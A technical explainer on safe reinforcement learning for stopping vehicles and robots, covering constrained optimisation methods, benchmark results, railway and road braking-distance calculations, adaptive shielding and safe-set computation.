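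The experiments used simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. On one task with a four-legged robot, proportional control damped the swings at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. Raising K_I alone could also remove them, but λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Ji and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their own benchmark, where the PID version earned similar rewards to the ordinary Lagrangian method and spent less of its training far above the limit.

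The gains still depend on the units of the reward. If the running example awarded 10 points per second instead of 1, the required multiplier would be 100 instead of 10. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost's influence on each policy update to match that of the reward. With this change, learning was nearly identical when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, trace the instability to the shape of the Lagrangian. Their policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in five steps by following the slope of the Lagrangian. Early in training, the estimates of reward and cost are poor, so this slope is erratic. They add a squared term, which gives the "augmented Lagrangian". The weight on cost then becomes max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c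 − h)), where Q_c is the predicted future cost of an action, h is the limit, and ρ sets the strength of the correction.

This correction is close to proportional control, except that it acts on the predicted cost of each action instead of the measured average. Training was most stable with ρ between 0.5 and 2. Adding the same correction to a conventional agent brought no consistent improvement, so it does not explain the results alone. Cheng and colleagues credit the diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct good actions at once.

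All these methods have limited theoretical guarantees. Stooke and colleagues cite proofs that the ordinary Lagrangian method converges to the best policy within the limit, but the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and many policies during training may violate the limit. For the PID version, they extend an older convergence result for a single equality constraint and leave a more rigorous analysis to future work.

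### Bounding each policy update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to respect the limit throughout training. It has no multiplier that builds up over time. Each update looks for the policy π with the highest reward that satisfies two conditions:

J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π_k, π) ≤ δ.

Here π_k is the current policy, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The second condition defines a "trust region", within which data from the current policy still give fairly good estimates of the new policy's reward and cost. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as much as possible without regard to the reward.

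According to Stooke and colleagues, constrained policy optimization (CPO) guarantees that every update nearly satisfies the limit. The guarantee is based on a bound on how much the expected returns of two nearby policies can differ. In practice, CPO uses approximations, and Ji and colleagues warn that these occasionally produce bad updates. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

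The recovery step can also trap the agent. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) construct a task in which the agent can earn a reward only by entering a second state, where one action is safe and another risks a cost. If the agent still sometimes chooses the risky action, the fastest way to reduce its expected cost is always to enter that state less often. CPO therefore reduces visits to the state, the equivalent of keeping the vehicle parked, and never learns to enter it more often and act safely.

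Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation requires each update to achieve only a fixed share β of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, so the rest of the update can go towards reward. At β = 1 the method is essentially constrained policy optimisation (CPO), and the main experiments use β = 0.75. With β below 1, the exact update provably converges to the lowest achievable cost, and to the highest reward possible at that cost, if the task has finitely many states and actions. The practical version mixes a reward step with a cost step, and has a weaker guarantee that assumes exact gradients and sufficiently small steps.

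### The same average, different overshoots

All these algorithms satisfy the constraint as the designer writes it, so the definition of cost matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Suppose the cost is the distance past the line in metres, with an average limit of 0.1 m. A vehicle that overshoots by 0.1 m in every run meets the limit, and so does one that stops perfectly in 99% of runs and overshoots by 10 m in the rest. These outcomes are very different for a train that must not block a junction.

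The 10 m case is the highest average overshoot that this limit allows across the worst 1% of runs. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) show in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if a non-negative cost has mean μ, the worst fraction ε of outcomes can average at most μ/ε. The average reaches this bound when every other outcome has zero cost. With μ = 0.1 m and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10 m.

| Constraint | 10 m in 1% of runs | 0.1 m in every run |
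|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot at most 0.1 m | Met | Met |
| Average over the worst 5% of runs at most 0.1 m | Broken (2 m) | Met |
| Overshoot in at most 1% of runs | Met | Broken (100%) |
| Never past the line | Broken | Broken |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share of outcomes. A CVaR limit of 0.1 m on overshoot in the worst 5% of runs would allow the vehicle to overshoot by at most 0.5 m in 1% of runs. But it would still allow an overshoot of 50 m in one run out of 10,000, because the constraint averages over the worst 5%.

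Keswani and colleagues update the multiplier with the CVaR of recent episodes instead of their mean. The CVaR is never lower than the mean, so λ rises faster and falls more slowly. However, their main experiments use the worst half of episodes, which is a mild version of the idea. For the vehicle with the 10 m overshoots, the average over the worst half is 0.2 m, and halving the frequency of these overshoots would satisfy a 0.1 m limit. A smaller tail fraction ε is stricter but harder to estimate. Their bound on the estimation error grows with 1/√ε, so it is about seven times larger for the worst 1% than for the worst half. The CVaR also helps only if the recent episodes include an overshoot. If the agent overshoots in 1% of runs, more than a third of 100-episode windows contain no overshoot, and both the mean and the CVaR are then zero.

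**Chance constraints.** A chance constraint limits the probability of an event, in this case crossing the line. It is equivalent to an expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 for crossing, so the algorithms above work unchanged. Like a fixed penalty, it doesn't depend on how far past the line the vehicle goes. A designer who wants to limit both how often and how far the vehicle overshoots can set two limits, each with its own multiplier. If the limits were 1% on the overshoot rate and 0.02 m on the average distance across all runs, a vehicle that overshot in 1% of runs could go an average of 2 m past the line in those runs.

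**Every-state constraints.** In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) limit the predicted total of future discounted costs, Q_c, in every state the agent visits. They do this because the more obvious constraint, a low expected cost at every step, can fail when actions have delayed effects. A vehicle 28 m from the line at 17 m/s has incurred no cost yet, but it can no longer stop in time. In the running example, a certain overshoot seven steps ahead gives Q_c = 0.99⁷, or 0.93. This is far above their limit of 0.1, so the constraint is violated before the vehicle crosses the line.

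A limit on Q_c in every state also prevents the agent from offsetting the risk from dangerous starting positions with the lower risk from easy ones. It still allows some overshoot. With a limit of 0.1, the vehicle could be in a state from which it had a 10% chance of crossing the line seven steps later.

If the limit is exactly zero, the differences between the constraints disappear. Since costs can't be negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. But training with such a limit is hard. Zhang and colleagues report that with an episode limit near zero, agents often either fail to improve or exceed the limit anyway. In an episode of thousands of steps, at least one violation is likely, and it is hard to tell which action caused it. When the limit is zero, J − d is never negative, so λ in the Lagrangian method can never fall. This makes the results very sensitive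 to λ's starting value, as Wagner and colleagues found.

### The Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks

Most published comparisons of these algorithms include the velocity tasks in Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium. A simulated robot, such as a one-legged hopper or a swimmer, has to move forward by applying torques to its joints. For the hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* gives the reward at each step as

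r = w_h·(1 if upright) + w_v·(forward speed) − w_c·(control effort),

with a positive weight w for each term. Falling over ends the episode. The cost is 1 on each step where the robot's speed is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. For the hopper and walker only forward speed counts, and for the ant and humanoid speed in any direction.

*V-OCBF* (2025) lists speed thresholds of 0.74 m/s for the hopper, 3.21 for the half-cheetah, 2.62 for the ant, 2.34 for the walker and 0.23 for the swimmer. The usual limit is a total cost of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, so a robot may exceed its threshold for 2.5% of a full episode. With the listed step lengths, that is 1.25 s for the half-cheetah and 0.2 s for the hopper.

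In tests by Ji and colleagues, an agent trained without a constraint exceeded the velocity threshold on more than 900 steps per episode with the ant, half-cheetah, humanoid and walker. A Lagrangian version of the same algorithm reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. They write that all their constrained methods stayed within the cost limit on the velocity tasks, but their results table shows four exceptions among 48 combinations of method and robot. The worst had an average cost of about 60.

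### Results with a limit of 25

Keswani and colleagues tested their method, SL-SAC, on all six robots. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards varied actions. Besides the CVaR constraint, SL-SAC adds noise when training its reward estimates, to keep them from settling on poor solutions. The table gives average reward and cost per episode over five seeds (independent training runs), with 30 test episodes each. The paper reports computing times for a million training steps, but the results table doesn't state how long the agents trained.

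| Robot | SAC with Lagrangian: reward / cost | SAC with PID: reward / cost | SL-SAC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,707 / 13.7 | 1,823 / 4.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,777 / 7.2 | 2,646 / 12.4 | 2,828 / 0.0 |
| Hopper | 935 / 18.6 | 997 / 48.5 | 1,293 / 12.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,142 / 0.25 | 5,428 / 0.16 | 5,184 / 0.0 |
| Swimmer | 14.1 / 26.9 | 8.0 / 5.8 | 13.1 / 2.4 |
| Walker | 2,582 / 28.2 | 1,872 / 25.5 | 3,004 / 5.1 |

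SL-SAC was the only one of the three to keep its average cost below 25 on every robot, and it earned the most reward on four of them. But its cost on the hopper averaged 12.5 with a spread of ±23.4. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means some results were far above 25.

PID control did not help the final policies here. Across all the baselines, including a second pair built on another algorithm, the PID versions exceeded the limit in 6 of 12 cases and the plain Lagrangian versions in 3. These results don't contradict those of Stooke and colleagues, who tuned the gains by hand and used violations accumulated during training as their main measure. But they suggest that PID control is not a safe default without tuning.

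Cheng and colleagues trained their diffusion-based agent with ten seeds on the half-cheetah, hopper, ant and humanoid. They report that it met the cost limit on every task with competitive rewards, but they present these results as learning curves, which are hard to compare numerically with SL-SAC's results.

### Results with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero for all the existing methods they tested and trained each for 20 million steps with five seeds. They also measured the share of episodes with no violations, which is closer to what a train operator would want to know.

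| Method | Hopper: reward / cost | Hopper: clean episodes | Swimmer: reward / cost | Swimmer: clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 860 / 0.0003 | 100% | 49 / 0.87 | 98% |
| CPO | 880 / 0 | 100% | −3.8 / 0.016 | 99% |
| P3O | 110 / 0.028 | 98% | 110 / 0.22 | 88% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1,000 / 0.08 | 84% | 0.7 / 0.04 | 95% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 890 / 2.9 | 58% | 40 / 6.5 | 57% |

On the hopper, CPO did as well as the new method. On the swimmer, it was almost perfectly safe but sometimes moved backwards or stayed in place. The two Lagrangian methods were less reliable on the hopper, even though their average costs of 0.08 and 2.9 would be well below a limit of 25.

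In the swimmer results, P3O, a penalty-based method inspired by CPO, had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO but violated the threshold in six times as many episodes. Dividing average cost by the share of episodes with violations gives about 2 steps of speeding per violating episode for P3O and more than 40 for SB-TRPO. P3O therefore does better under an expected-cost constraint, while SB-TRPO does better under a chance constraint.

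Agents also tend to violate the constraint as much as the limit allows. When Wagner and colleagues raised CPO's limit on the swimmer from 0 to 15, the share of episodes without violations fell from 99% to 0.1%. They consider a positive limit unsuitable where any violation is catastrophic. Even with a limit of zero, no method was close to perfectly safe on their harder navigation tasks, and they recommend adding safeguards in deployment.

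### What the velocity tasks leave out

In the velocity tasks, a robot incurs a cost on the same step that it exceeds its speed threshold, and it can reduce further cost by slowing down. The vehicle in the running example incurs no cost until it reaches the line, seven steps after the decision that made overshoot unavoidable, and slowing down afterwards does not undo the crossing. An agent can do well on the velocity tasks by holding a steady speed just below the threshold, without having to estimate a stopping distance or start braking while everything still looks safe.

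The usual limit of 25 has no equivalent for line crossings either. A crossing counts as 1 and can happen only once per run, so this limit would permit an overshoot in every run. Counting each step spent beyond the line as 1 would make the limit usable, but would allow the vehicle to stay there for 12.5 s.

The velocity tasks are also fairly predictable. Ji and colleagues saw little difference between algorithms on them, and much stronger oscillations on navigation tasks, which are more random. Brakes that vary from run to run would make a stopping task more like the navigation tasks. A low cost on the velocity tasks therefore shows that an algorithm can trade speed against an immediate, repeatable cost, which is easier than learning where to brake.

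## Estimating the stopping distance

In constrained learning, the agent has to learn where to brake. A shield needs an estimate of the stopping distance at every step, as does anyone checking an agent's behaviour against the physics. For a vehicle moving along a line, the calculation takes only a few lines of algebra, but it depends on how well the brakes will work, which is harder to determine.

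### Delay and one more step of acceleration

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate B from speed v stops after v/B seconds. Its average speed is v/2, so it travels v²/(2B). At 16.9 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 28.6 m, the distance at which the fastest run in the example begins to brake.

If the brakes respond after a delay of δ seconds, the vehicle travels an extra vδ metres before it starts to slow. A delay of 0.5 s adds 8.5 m and brings the total to 37.0 m.

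The agent in the running example can do worse than coast during that half-second. Once it has chosen an acceleration, it cannot change it until the next control step. Suppose it chooses full acceleration A for a step of T seconds. The vehicle covers vT + AT²/2, reaches a speed of v + AT, and then needs (v + AT)²/2B to stop. If it is now at position x and the line is at e, a shield can safely permit the acceleration only if

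x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

At 16.9 m/s, the three distances are 8.45 m, 0.25 m and 32.0 m. The vehicle therefore needs 40.7 m in front of it to accelerate for one more step and then stop, compared with 28.6 m if it brakes immediately.

Feng and colleagues use this test in their simplest train shield. If the vehicle braked fully from now on, it would stop at x + v²/2B. Full braking doesn't move this point, because each metre travelled shortens the remaining braking distance by a metre. Acceleration moves it forward, but the test allows this only if the point will still be at or before the line when the step ends. A vehicle that starts with enough room to stop therefore always has enough room.

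In the earlier example, where a shield had to reject another half-second of full acceleration for a vehicle at 64 m and 16 m/s, the test fails by just over a metre. If full braking were the only alternative, the vehicle would stop 10.4 m short of the line. An agent that can choose intermediate values does better, because the test, with u in place of A, accepts any acceleration up to 1.36 m/s².

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a version for a car approaching a stop sign at position m. With b for braking and ε for the longest control step, the car may accelerate if

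2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

This is the previous test multiplied by 2B. At 16.9 m/s the right side is 407, and dividing by 2B = 10 gives 40.7 m again. The condition is only as accurate as the model's equations of motion, as Fulton and colleagues stress. A real car also has to estimate m from its cameras and other sensors. If it places the sign 2 m too far away, it can overshoot by 2 m even with perfect brakes.

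### Brakes, slope, load and grip

The test assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and always deliver 5 m/s². The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the 28.6 m.

| Change | Assumed value | Distance to stop from 16.9 m/s | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake build-up | Force rises steadily over 0.5 s | 32.7 m | 4.2 m |
| Jerk limit | Braking increases by 5 m/s² each second | 36.8 m | 8.2 m |
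| Slope | 5% downhill | 31.7 m | 3.1 m |
| Load | 20% more mass, same brake force | 34.3 m | 5.7 m |
| Grip | Friction coefficient of 0.3 | 48.5 m | 20.0 m |
| Speed error | True speed 3% above the measured speed | 30.3 m | 1.7 m |

If braking builds up steadily over t seconds to its full deceleration B, the stopping distance from speed v increases by vt/2 − Bt²/24. The second term is tiny here, so the build-up adds almost the same distance as a delay of t/2 seconds.

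Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and designers limit it for passengers' comfort and safety. With a limit of 5 m/s³, a vehicle travelling at constant speed takes 1 s to reach a deceleration of 5 m/s², which adds 8.2 m to the stopping distance. If the vehicle is still accelerating at 2 m/s² when it begins to brake, the change takes 1.4 s and adds 16.7 m.

On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces deceleration by 0.49 m/s². That is a tenth of the example vehicle's maximum deceleration, but half that of a train that brakes at 1 m/s², so the train would need almost twice the distance it needs to stop on level track.

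Grip limits a vehicle's deceleration to the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of a slippery road, the limit is 2.9 m/s² however good the brakes are. Extra load then makes little difference to the braking distance, because a heavier vehicle presses harder on the road and gets more grip. On a dry road, where the brakes are the limit, the braking distance increases in proportion to the vehicle's total mass.

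The effects also compound, so with the build-up, the slope and the extra load together, the vehicle needs 43.6 m to stop, about 2 m more than adding up the separate figures would give.

### Railway braking curves

The European Train Control System (ETCS) performs a calculation of this kind several times a second. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the method. The on-board computer works backwards from the stopping point to find, for each speed, the last position from which the emergency brake could stop the train in time. It then allows for the distance the train covers while the brakes build up, accounting for its current acceleration and errors in the measured speed. If the train passes the resulting limit, the computer commands the emergency brake.

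The calculation does not use the braking rate that the train normally achieves. It uses a lower, "guaranteed" rate:

guaranteed rate = nominal rate × K_dry × (K_wet + w(1 − K_wet)).

The slope then adds to this rate or subtracts from it.

K_dry covers variation on dry rails, which arises because brake pads and cylinders differ and components sometimes fail. Engineers can simulate many emergency stops with randomly varied components (Monte Carlo simulation) to find the share of the nominal rate that the train reaches with a given confidence. Meyer, Chavagnat and Bourgeteau (2011), in *Computation of the safe emergency braking deceleration for trains operated by ETCS/ERTMS*, start by allocating an overall safety target. The current European standard, EN 17997:2025, includes guidance on the simulations, according to iTeh's catalogue entry *Definition of ETCS brake curve parameters for Gamma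 trains* (2025).

K_wet accounts for the loss of braking on wet rails. Engineers take it from field tests because this loss is too hard to model statistically. The weight w lets a railway relax the factor where its rails offer better grip than the reference condition. The full reduction applies at w = 0, and none applies at w = 1.

The train operator supplies K_dry for each of several confidence levels, and the company that runs the track chooses the level. In one of the agency's examples the level is 99.999999%, which means a one in 100 million chance that an emergency stop on dry rails falls short of the dry-rail rate. The chance that the computer fails to command the brakes at all is separate and has a target of one failure in a billion hours.

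That example is a three-coach passenger train travelling at 160 km/h down a 1% slope. It receives its first indication to brake 2,107 m before the stopping point. This distance breaks down as follows (the parts differ from the total by a metre because of rounding).

| Part of the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Driver's time to respond to the first indication, 9 s | 400 |
| Driver's time to correct overspeed, 4 s | 178 |
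| Error in measured speed, 2.98% | 81 |
| Brake build-up, 3.5 s | 156 |
| Slope | 144 |
| Dry-rail factor | 310 |
| Wet-rail factor | 77 |
| Braking at the nominal rate | 760 |

Even without the two allowances for the driver, the train has about twice the distance it needs to stop at the nominal rate. An automatic controller could omit most of the 578 m allowed for the driver, but it would need an allowance for its own control step. Applying the train example's dry-rail factor of about 0.71 to the running example would lower B from 5 to 3.55 m/s² and lengthen the stop from 28.6 m to 40.2 m.

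Brakes take much longer to build up on long freight trains. The European Railway Agency gives 12.8 s for a 600 m freight train, which travels 356 m in that time at 100 km/h.

Better information about the brakes shortens the estimated stopping distance. If the make-up of a train varies from day to day, staff enter a single figure for its braking power, and the computer converts this into a deceleration and a build-up time. When the agency used this method for the three-coach train, the estimate rose from 2,107 to 2,464 m. A train at 160 km/h takes 8 s to cover the extra 357 m, which also limits how closely one train can follow another at full speed.

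### Safe distances between cars

A car often has to stop behind something that is itself moving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for the distance that self-driving cars should keep. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying these rules in a lane do not collide. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance is

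max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b_min − w²/2b_max).

Here v is the speed of the rear car, w is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the maximum acceleration. The printed formula leaves out the ρ² in the second term. The first three terms are the one-step test, with the reaction time in place of the control step. The last term is the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

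RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its reaction time and then brakes at only b_min, the minimum braking required of it in an emergency, while the car in front brakes at b_max, the hardest it could brake. With both cars at 16.9 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s, b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay at least 22.9 m behind. Assuming that the car in front could brake no harder than 5 m/s² would reduce this to 12.2 m. Behind a stationary car, the last term is zero and the distance is 40.7 m, as before. Two such cars approaching each other in one lane would need 81.5 m between them, because RSS requires both to stop.

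The proof does not specify which values to use. IEEE, an engineering association that sets many technical standards, describes two options in its *Overview of P2846* (2022). A designer could assume that someone might jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, uses the second option. According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that designers must consider in various scenarios. A companion guide from 2024 covers finding suitable values and states that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

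Railways first choose the probability that a train will achieve its assumed braking rate, then derive the rate from that probability. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the designer chooses the braking rates directly, and the proof doesn't establish how likely real cars are to stay within them.

### Measuring the brakes during the run

A fixed worst-case bound has to cover the weakest brakes the vehicle might have and the steepest slope it might meet. Feng and colleagues start from such bounds but tighten them as measurements come in, so the shield gradually permits more actions. They call this adaptive shielding.

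**Unknown response to commands.** In one example, a train that receives the command u accelerates at θu + φ, for unknown constants θ and φ. θ could represent worn brakes or an unusual load, and φ a steady push from wind or slope. The shield keeps lower and upper bounds θ_min and θ_max on θ, and an upper bound φ_max on φ. It can then rely on braking of at least θ_min·B − φ_max, and must allow for acceleration of up to θ_max·A + φ_max.

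If θ is between 0.8 and 1.2 and φ is at most 0.2 m/s² in the running example, the vehicle can rely on only 3.8 m/s² of braking and might accelerate at as much as 2.6 m/s². At 16.9 m/s, it therefore needs 52.4 m to accelerate for one more step and then stop. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and φ to at most 0.05 m/s², this distance falls to 43.1 m.

The shield estimates θ by dividing the difference between the accelerations measured under two commands by the difference between the commands, which cancels φ. Feng and colleagues specify this shield but do not evaluate it. Their printed test uses θ_max for every command, which is not cautious enough for partial braking. A command of −2 m/s² might produce only −1.6 m/s², but the test would use −2.4 m/s². A builder should use whichever bound on θ gives the greater signed acceleration.

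The unknown slope is harder to handle because it changes along the track. Feng and colleagues write its effect on the acceleration as f(x), and assume that f never exceeds a known limit F and changes by at most k for each metre travelled. A measurement at one place therefore also narrows the range of possible slopes nearby.

In the first train experiment, A and B are both 4 m/s², F is 3 m/s², k is 0.0025 m/s² per metre, and the train starts at 30 m/s. If the shield uses only F, it must account for the possibility that the train gains 7 m/s in the next second and then brakes at 1 m/s². It would therefore let the train accelerate only if at least 718 m remained. On a track known to be flat, 177 m would be enough.

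Suppose a measurement shows that f is at most 0.2 m/s² at the train's current position. Over the next 718 m it can rise by at most 0.0025 × 718, or 1.8 m/s², so it stays below 2.0 m/s² until the train has stopped. The train can therefore rely on braking at 2.0 m/s², and its stopping distance falls to 375 m.

**Noisy measurements.** Since sensors are inaccurate, the shield has to add a margin to each reading. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a margin of 5.6σ is too small only once in 100 million readings. Averaging n readings shrinks this margin by a factor of √n, but it uses older readings, and each metre travelled since a reading adds k to the bound.

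Whether sensor noise or the distance travelled since a reading matters more depends on the track and the sensor. In one test setting, σ is 0.001 m/s² and k is 0.002. The margin for a single reading is only 0.006 m/s², but a reading taken 100 m earlier adds 0.2 m/s², so the shield should use fresh readings. In another setting, σ is 1 m/s² and k is 0.00001. A single reading requires a margin of 5.6 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, so the shield has to average many readings. It can include older ones because 100 m of travel adds only 0.001 m/s².

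Each statistical estimate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over a long run. The designer limits the risk of overshoot for the whole run, and each estimate uses up part of this safety budget. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its existing estimates but makes no new ones, so the total risk stays within the limit.

This guarantee depends on two rules. The choice of readings to average must not depend on their values, because a shield that took ten readings and kept the most favourable would be wrong far too often. The shield also must not reuse a reading in a later control step, because the train's position by then may depend on that reading. Within these rules, the agent can learn when to use the budget and how much of it to use.

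### Results of the train experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the slope shield on the station-stopping task described earlier. In the first experiment, the track was the same in every run. In the other two, its shape varied from run to run. One of these used irregular tracks and an accurate sensor, and the other used smooth tracks and a noisy sensor. The table shows average test returns over three training runs, with the average number of overshoots during training in brackets.

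| Method | Same track | Irregular track, accurate sensor | Smooth track, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 8.3 (111) | 10.0 (103) | 9.5 (94) |
| Shield with fixed bounds | 5.5 (0) | 5.8 (0) | 5.8 (0) |
| Adaptive shield | 7.0 (0) | 9.1 (0) | 9.1 (0) |
| Adaptive, estimating every step | – | 9.6 (0) | 6.4 (0) |
| Adaptive, estimating every 20 steps | – | 8.5 (0) | 8.7 (0) |

In the first experiment, a successful run earned 10 points minus 0.05 per second. If every run succeeded, the returns correspond to travel times of about 35 s without a shield, 61 s with the adaptive shield and 91 s with fixed bounds. The adaptive shield added roughly half as much time as fixed bounds did. The other two experiments added a bonus for unspent budget, so their returns cannot be converted to travel times.

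The agents with the fixed-bound shield also received the slope estimates as inputs, so their lower returns came from the shield's longer stopping distances rather than from a lack of information about the track.

The adaptive shield followed a fixed rule for averaging in the first experiment, but in the other two the agent learned when to average. The learned timing scored 9.1 in both settings, while each fixed schedule did clearly worse in one of them. On the irregular track, though, estimating at every step did slightly better than the learned timing.

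The choice of statistical formula also matters. In the first experiment, sensor errors were spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², and Feng and colleagues tried two inequalities for bounding their average. For 20 readings and a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.35 m/s². Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 39 m/s², about ten times the train's full braking. The shield using Chebyshev's inequality scored 5.4, no better than fixed bounds.

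The main results used a budget of 10⁻³ for all of the training on the same track, and 10⁻⁷ per run in the other experiments. Feng and colleagues also tested a range of per-run budgets on the smooth track with the noisy sensor. A budget of 0.1 led to about 124 overshoots in training, at least as many as without a shield. A budget of 10⁻³ led to one overshoot in three training runs, and budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less led to none. Reducing the budget from 0.1 to 10⁻⁹ lowered the return from 10.2 to 8.6. A per-run budget also has to allow for the number of runs. With no more than 100 steps per run, 400,000 training steps contain at least 4,000 runs, so a budget of 10⁻⁷ per run puts the guaranteed limit for the whole of training at 0.0004 or higher.

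The same method works when the unknown is the position of the boundary. In another experiment, a robot had to cross a river at night by a bridge that it could locate only with a lamp. Without a shield, it fell into the river about 326 times during training. With the adaptive shield, it never fell in, and it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank to the bridge. With fixed bounds, it never crossed, because the evidence that the bridge was there was never strong enough for the shield to allow it.

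### Worst-case, statistical and learned estimates

A worst-case bound needs no probabilities, and it holds for every run in which the brakes and the slope stay within the assumed range. It can also be very long, like the 718 m in the train example.

Statistical bounds on stopping distance are shorter, but they still rest on worst-case assumptions. Feng and colleagues' shield needs values for F and k and a correct description of the sensor noise. If the track steepens faster than k allows, a budget of 10⁻⁷ offers no protection. The railways' 99.999999% figure also depends on the model of how brake components vary and fail. Nobody could check that figure by stopping trains, because 95% confidence in it would require about 300 million emergency stops without a shortfall.

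A third option is to train a model to predict the stopping distance from past stops. The model can learn effects that a formula leaves out, such as brakes fading as they heat up. But training usually minimises the average squared error, so the model predicts roughly the mean distance, and about half of all stops will be longer. It is better to train the model to predict the distance that, say, 99.9% of stops stay within, but this requires thousands of examples to include even a few stops that exceed it.

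Some learned models also estimate their own uncertainty. The most common in this field is the Gaussian process, which gives a range for an unknown function based on nearby data and an assumption about how smooth the function is. Feng and colleagues object that this assumption is almost impossible to check by experiment, whereas a surveyor could at least check a limit on how fast a slope changes. The objection is fair. Their own noise model also needs checking against real sensors, though the objection applies less to it. Learned models can still be useful inside a shield, as discussed in a later section.

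### Estimates that are too short or too long

If the estimate is s metres too short, the vehicle starts braking s metres too late and crosses the line at a speed of √(2Bs). If it is too long, the vehicle brakes earlier than necessary and arrives later. The table gives both results for the running example.

| Error in the estimate | Too short: speed at the line | Too long: time lost |
|---|---|---|
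| 1 m | 3.2 m/s | 0.06 s |
| 5 m | 7.1 m/s | 0.31 s |
| 10 m | 10.0 m/s | 0.64 s |

Overestimating the stopping distance loses time in proportion to the error, at about 0.06 s per metre. When the distance is underestimated, the crossing speed grows with the square root of the error, so even a small underestimate is serious. The designer should therefore add a margin rather than use an estimate that is right on average.

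The penalty from the earlier section determines how large the margin should be. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the task deducts one point per second and 100 points for an overshoot. Each extra metre of margin then loses 0.06 points, so it is worth adding as long as it lowers the overshoot rate by more than 0.06 percentage points. The best margin is 6.8 m, which adds about 0.4 s and leaves an overshoot rate of 0.03%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lengthens the margin by only 1.2 m.

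That last result depends on the normal distribution, which makes large errors extremely rare, but real brakes can partly fail. If they deliver only half their usual force in one run out of 1,000, the vehicle needs 57.1 m to stop from 16.9 m/s in that run, and an 8 m margin is far too small. Planning every run for half-strength brakes adds 1.6 s, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an overshoot exceeds about 1,600 points.

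## Finding the states from which a stop is still possible

A vehicle travelling at 16.9 m/s needs 28.6 m to stop, so if it is 20 m from the line, it will overshoot. The shield therefore has to check whether the vehicle is still in the safe set, the set of states from which overshoot can be avoided. If it checked only whether the vehicle had passed the line, it would intervene too late to prevent overshoot.

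In every state in the safe set, the vehicle has not crossed the line and at least one action keeps it in the set. Even a very small set can have the second property, called control invariance. The parked positions alone have it, since a parked vehicle can stay parked, but a shield based on them would never let the vehicle move. Designers therefore want the largest set with both properties, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the maximal safe set and other authors call the viability kernel.

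### A safe set on a small grid

Suppose the vehicle moves along a row of cells and its speed is a whole number of cells per step. At each step, it changes its speed by at most one and then moves. If it brakes fully from speed 4, it moves 3, 2 and then 1 cells, so it needs 6 free cells before the line. If it holds speed 4 for one more step before braking, it moves another 4 cells, so it needs 10. The table gives the free cells needed for each choice.

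| Speed | Brake now | Hold speed for one step, then brake | Accelerate for one step, then brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The "brake now" column defines the safe set, and the shield uses the other two to determine when to allow the faster actions. At speed 4 with 8 free cells, only braking is safe, because holding speed for one step would leave 4 free cells and the vehicle would then need 6 to stop.

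### Safety games

The hand calculation relied on knowing that full braking is the best way to avoid the line. A more general algorithm finds the same set without that knowledge. It treats the task as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent chooses among the outcomes that the action can have. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Mark every state that violates the safety condition.
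2. Remove every action that can lead to a marked state, even if it has other outcomes that are safe.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The unmarked states are the safe set, and the remaining actions are those the shield allows. The algorithm always finishes on a finite grid because it can remove each action from each state only once.

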